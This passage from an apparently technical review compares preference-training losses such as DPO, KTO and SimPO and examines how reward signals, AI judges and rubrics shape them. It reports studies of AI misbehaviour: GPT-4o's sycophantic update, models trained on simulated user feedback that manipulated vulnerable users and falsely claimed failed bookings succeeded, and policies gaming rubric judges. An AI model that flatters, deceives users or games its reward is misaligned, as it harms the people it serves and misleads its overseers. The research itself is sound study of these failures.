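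Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between prompts. Training with a pointwise loss can shift the scores of all the responses to a prompt up or down together, which uses some of the model's capacity without improving the ranking. Such a shift does not lower a pairwise loss. This resembles the problem of the missing V*, since all four pointwise losses use the same zero point for every prompt. The benchmark does not include DRO-V, PIPA or QRPO, which were designed to adjust for the prompt. All its training data were paired, so the results show how well each loss works on pairs, not on user logs.

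Some methods are also more sensitive to their settings than others. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) found that DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO performed similarly at their best settings but behaved very differently at other settings, where the length-normalised version was more stable. This stability may matter more than the best score to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

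*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared KTO with other methods but used the same settings for all of them instead of tuning each one. The table shows GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, given in billions of parameters.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
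| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

KTO was level with DPO or slightly ahead up to 3 billion parameters and behind at 7 billion, while SimPO went from last to first as model size increased. The scores at 3 billion mostly reflect formatting, since the starting model scored 62.9 when the grader accepted answers in any format. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what KTO's inventors recommend, may have held KTO back. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), an earlier and larger benchmark, covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. Li points out that it used a single model size, so it could not have detected these changes in ranking.

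Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, including KTO. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Five runs can miss a real difference of several points, so these results don't show that the methods perform equally well. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, but the difference wasn't significant.

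Random variation between runs is hard to measure. Li discovered that a software fault had made supposedly different runs identical, and warns that the fault probably affects other studies. After the repair, DPO seemed more stable than KTO, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs, compared with 1.8 for KTO. But DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 in the test of 20 losses, which used a model of the same size.

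## How far each approach depends on its reward signal

A stable method can still train a bad model if its signal rewards the wrong answers. Single-response methods get their signals from user clicks, AI ratings, programs that check answers, and reward models. Several of these sources rely on comparisons, so single-response methods often still depend on comparisons made at an earlier stage.

### Where the scores come from

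| Method | Signal in its main experiments | Where comparisons came in |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Good-or-bad labels | The labels came from split preference pairs |
| BCO | Good-or-bad labels | Split pairs, except for HelpSteer2's ratings |
| DRO-V | UltraFeedback scores | GPT-4 saw four responses together for four of the five scores |
| A*-PO | Answer checks | Nowhere |
| QRPO (chat) | ArmoRM scores | ArmoRM learned partly from pairs |
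| REBEL, preference distillation | Differences in reward-model scores | The reward models learned at least partly from pairs |

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make these ratings consistent, the researchers put all four responses in the same request so GPT-4 could compare them while scoring. GPT-4 also gave each response a fifth, overall score in a separate request that contained only that response.

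A rating from the joint requests therefore partly reflects the other three responses, even in a record that no longer contains them. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages of the four joint ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same human preference data to both. The first agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. They suggest that seeing the responses together may have helped. Rating four qualities separately may also have helped, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

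ArmoRM's name is short for "absolute-rating multi-objective reward model", but pairs helped to shape it too. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it in stages:

1. They started from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that some of them had earlier helped to train on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. They froze that model and added a layer that predicts absolute ratings for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness.
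3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each quality, chosen so that the result was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
4. They trained a small network on ten sets of preference pairs to decide how much each quality should count for a given prompt.

The last stage again uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so nothing in it keeps the overall level of the scores consistent across prompts.

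Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a judge, a language model that evaluates responses, to write a critique and a score for one response at a time. The training data consist entirely of pairs. The judge scores both responses several times, and training rewards it when the preferred response gets the higher scores. Scoring responses individually saves computation, since eight responses need eight evaluations instead of 28 pairwise comparisons. Song and colleagues describe the scores as comparable across sets of candidate responses. That makes sense for answers to the same prompt, but a developer who applies a single cutoff to all prompts assumes that a given score means the same thing for each prompt, which the training does not ensure.

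Programs that check answers avoid this problem because they apply the same standard to every prompt and need no other solution for comparison. A*-PO's main experiments use such checks, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers, one with a true score of 4 and the other 6. A judge overrates answers on the second prompt's topic, scoring both of that prompt's answers 3 points too high.

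| | Prompt 1, worse answer | Prompt 1, better answer | Prompt 2, worse answer | Prompt 2, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge's score | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Judge's score minus V* (β = 1) | −1.43 | +0.57 | −1.43 | +0.57 |
| Label with a shared cutoff of 6.5 | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

The inflation is harmless to DPO and REBEL, because the better answer still scores 2 points higher on both prompts. It is also harmless to methods that estimate V* from the same scores, such as DRO-V, A*-PO and OAPL, because V* rises by 3 too. However, DRO-V's value network has to learn that this topic gets higher scores, and A*-PO has to use the same judge in both of its stages. QRPO is unaffected because the answers' ranks don't change.

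The same inflation is harmful when the cutoff is shared. KTO and BCO would lower the probability of the better answer to the first prompt and raise that of the worse answer to the second. DRO-P, which uses one value for a whole batch, has the same weakness. PIPA would do less harm, because it could learn that all answers to the second prompt count as good and then leave their probabilities unchanged. But it couldn't recover the difference in quality that is missing from the labels.

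Subtraction removes only the part of an error that both answers share. Suppose the judge adds 3 points for flattery, and only the worse answer to the first prompt is flattering. That answer now scores 7 and the better one 6. DPO gets the wrong label, and V* becomes 6.62, which puts the flattering answer 0.38 above the threshold and the better one 0.62 below it. Every method in the table of signals would then favour the flattering answer.

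A rater's strictness is another shared error. It cancels when one person judges both answers in a pair, but DRO-V can't correct for it because its value function depends only on the prompt. A strict rater's low scores will therefore make the model less likely to produce whichever answers that person rated.

Random errors in the scores can also distort the estimate of V*. A*-PO and OAPL average the exponentials of the scores, which gives too much weight to scores that are high by chance. With normally distributed errors and many samples, this raises the estimate by the variance of the errors divided by 2β. If the judge's scores for the same response have a standard deviation of 0.5, the increase is 0.25 at β = 1/2. DRO-V fits the scores themselves, so random errors average out.

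The scale of the scores also affects the result. *reward-lens* (2026) reports score gaps between better and worse responses of 4 to 10 units under the reward model Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 under ArmoRM. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.6, while a gap of 5 multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹. A developer who changes reward models therefore has to choose β again, unless the method uses only the order of the scores, as DPO and QRPO do.

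### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy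 in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's assessment is good evidence that thumbs-up data can reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI calls the assessment early and gives no results with the signal removed. It also doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into rewards, so the case doesn't test KTO or any other particular loss.

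The checks before release also failed to prevent the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme version of this problem. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model as follows:

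1. The model replied to simulated users in a range of situations.
2. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trained the model on these labels for one pass, and the cycle began again.

The situations included therapy-like conversations, political questions, and advice for people considering something harmful, such as starting to smoke. In another set, the model tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error.

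The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The trained model encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted approval, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning these users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give them that encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. It could pick out the vulnerable users by descriptions of their character or, in another test, by their favourite colour. When vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable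 users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when these data made up as much as 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking at all, which the filter often missed. Counting the removed conversations as bad examples was not a clear improvement.

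The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests gave little warning of unsafe behavior. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not make the models much safer in the therapy setting.

The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often this would happen with real users. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO. Their evidence supports this, since an earlier version that only imitated the highest-rated conversations gave similar results, though it learned more slowly and less reliably.

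### Would paired feedback have helped?

Paired feedback from the same users would probably not have prevented either problem. In the simulated therapy conversations, a vulnerable user who rates encouragement to gamble at 9 and honest advice at 4 would also choose the encouragement in a direct comparison. The error affects the rating of only one response, so comparing the two doesn't cancel it.

Each situation produced only one conversation per round, so the cutoffs for thumbs-up and thumbs-down compared different users. An ordinary reply could get a thumbs-up because its user was generous. Paired responses would have removed this weakness. They might also have helped in the booking setting, because a user who saw "your flight is booked" beside "the booking failed" would have reason to be suspicious.

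In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI already had some paired feedback. It tested updates on small groups of users with measures that included side-by-side comparisons and thumbs-up ratings, and the overall results looked good. OpenAI didn't publish the comparisons separately, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges are more vulnerable to flattery when they compare responses than when they score them separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing responses directly strengthened AI judges' bias towards long answers and an authoritative tone. Human users may react differently.

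Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point out that one response is not enough to identify sycophancy, because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. They therefore ask the question again without the opinion and check whether the answer changes. An ordinary pair of responses doesn't provide this information, since both answer the prompt that contains the opinion.

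They also show that comparisons can produce a reward that favours sycophancy even when the instructions discourage it. Three models ranked responses according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy, and the researchers fitted a reward to each model's rankings. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy, while Qwen's was roughly neutral and GPT-OSS's opposed it. Adding a penalty for sycophancy made all three trained models less sensitive to whether users said they liked or disliked a text.

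Who gives the feedback seems to matter more than whether it comes in pairs. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor manipulation to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Scores from judges and rubrics

Researchers have tried to improve single-response scores by using language models as judges. A score can be more informative than a forced choice when two answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average scores given to the competing responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, but they often changed their choice when the comparison was repeated.

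Scores also have problems, including inflation and inconsistent standards. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) addresses these by training small judges on both single scores and comparisons built from the same items. The trained judge scores one response at a time, but its training again uses comparisons.

A rubric makes the standard explicit by listing weighted criteria for answers to a particular prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each one. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets the first and third criteria, its score is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Because each prompt has its own criteria, a score of 0.7 may be easy to reach on one prompt and hard on another. Training a policy on rubric scores therefore still requires a separate threshold for each prompt. Much of this research uses GRPO, which gets that threshold from the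 scores of a group of answers to the same prompt.

Good judges apply rubrics fairly reliably to fixed answers. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 100 responses. The human and AI verdicts agreed on 90.9% of the criteria by weight, and their total scores favoured the same response in 96.0% of 50 pairs. Some responses were written to score very high or very low, which made many pairs easier to judge.

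Small models were also tested as substitutes for GPT-4o as the judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o on 52% of the criteria by weight when it wrote out its verdicts, and on 88% when a simple classifier predicted the verdicts from its internal state. When used as the reward source on science questions, the version with the classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.23 to 0.64. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.59 and took about 11 times as long to judge.

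*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The table covers answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to medical and science questions before training.

| Training judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
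|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

These error rates greatly understate the problem once training begins. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked the criteria it had newly received credit for. At first, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these credits on medical questions and 63% on science questions. By the end, they rejected 65% and 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rates stayed between 15% and 28%. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the judge wrongly credits, so a judge that is 90% accurate on a fixed set of answers can be much less accurate on the answers it ends up rewarding.

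Common mistakes by the judges included crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, treating something unstated as present, and accepting a related claim in place of the required one. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was similar for both.

A more accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judges preferred the original model without the rubric even though AI judges usually favour long answers.

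The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including certain content. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see whether a 4-billion-parameter model would exploit them. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training. The model originally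 scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark. Training with the unaltered judge raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that only some of them receive still affects training.

Developers can watch for this kind of gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to game the training judge, though a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. To make gaming harder, the method also randomly leaves out some criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) complements this by repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

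Rubrics can also limit which biases a reward picks up from preference data. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preferences between job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models reproduced much of the bias, while those trained with a rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype. The rubric was used only to select the best of a fixed set of responses for the model to imitate. The researchers leave open whether the protection would hold if a policy kept generating new answers to raise its score.
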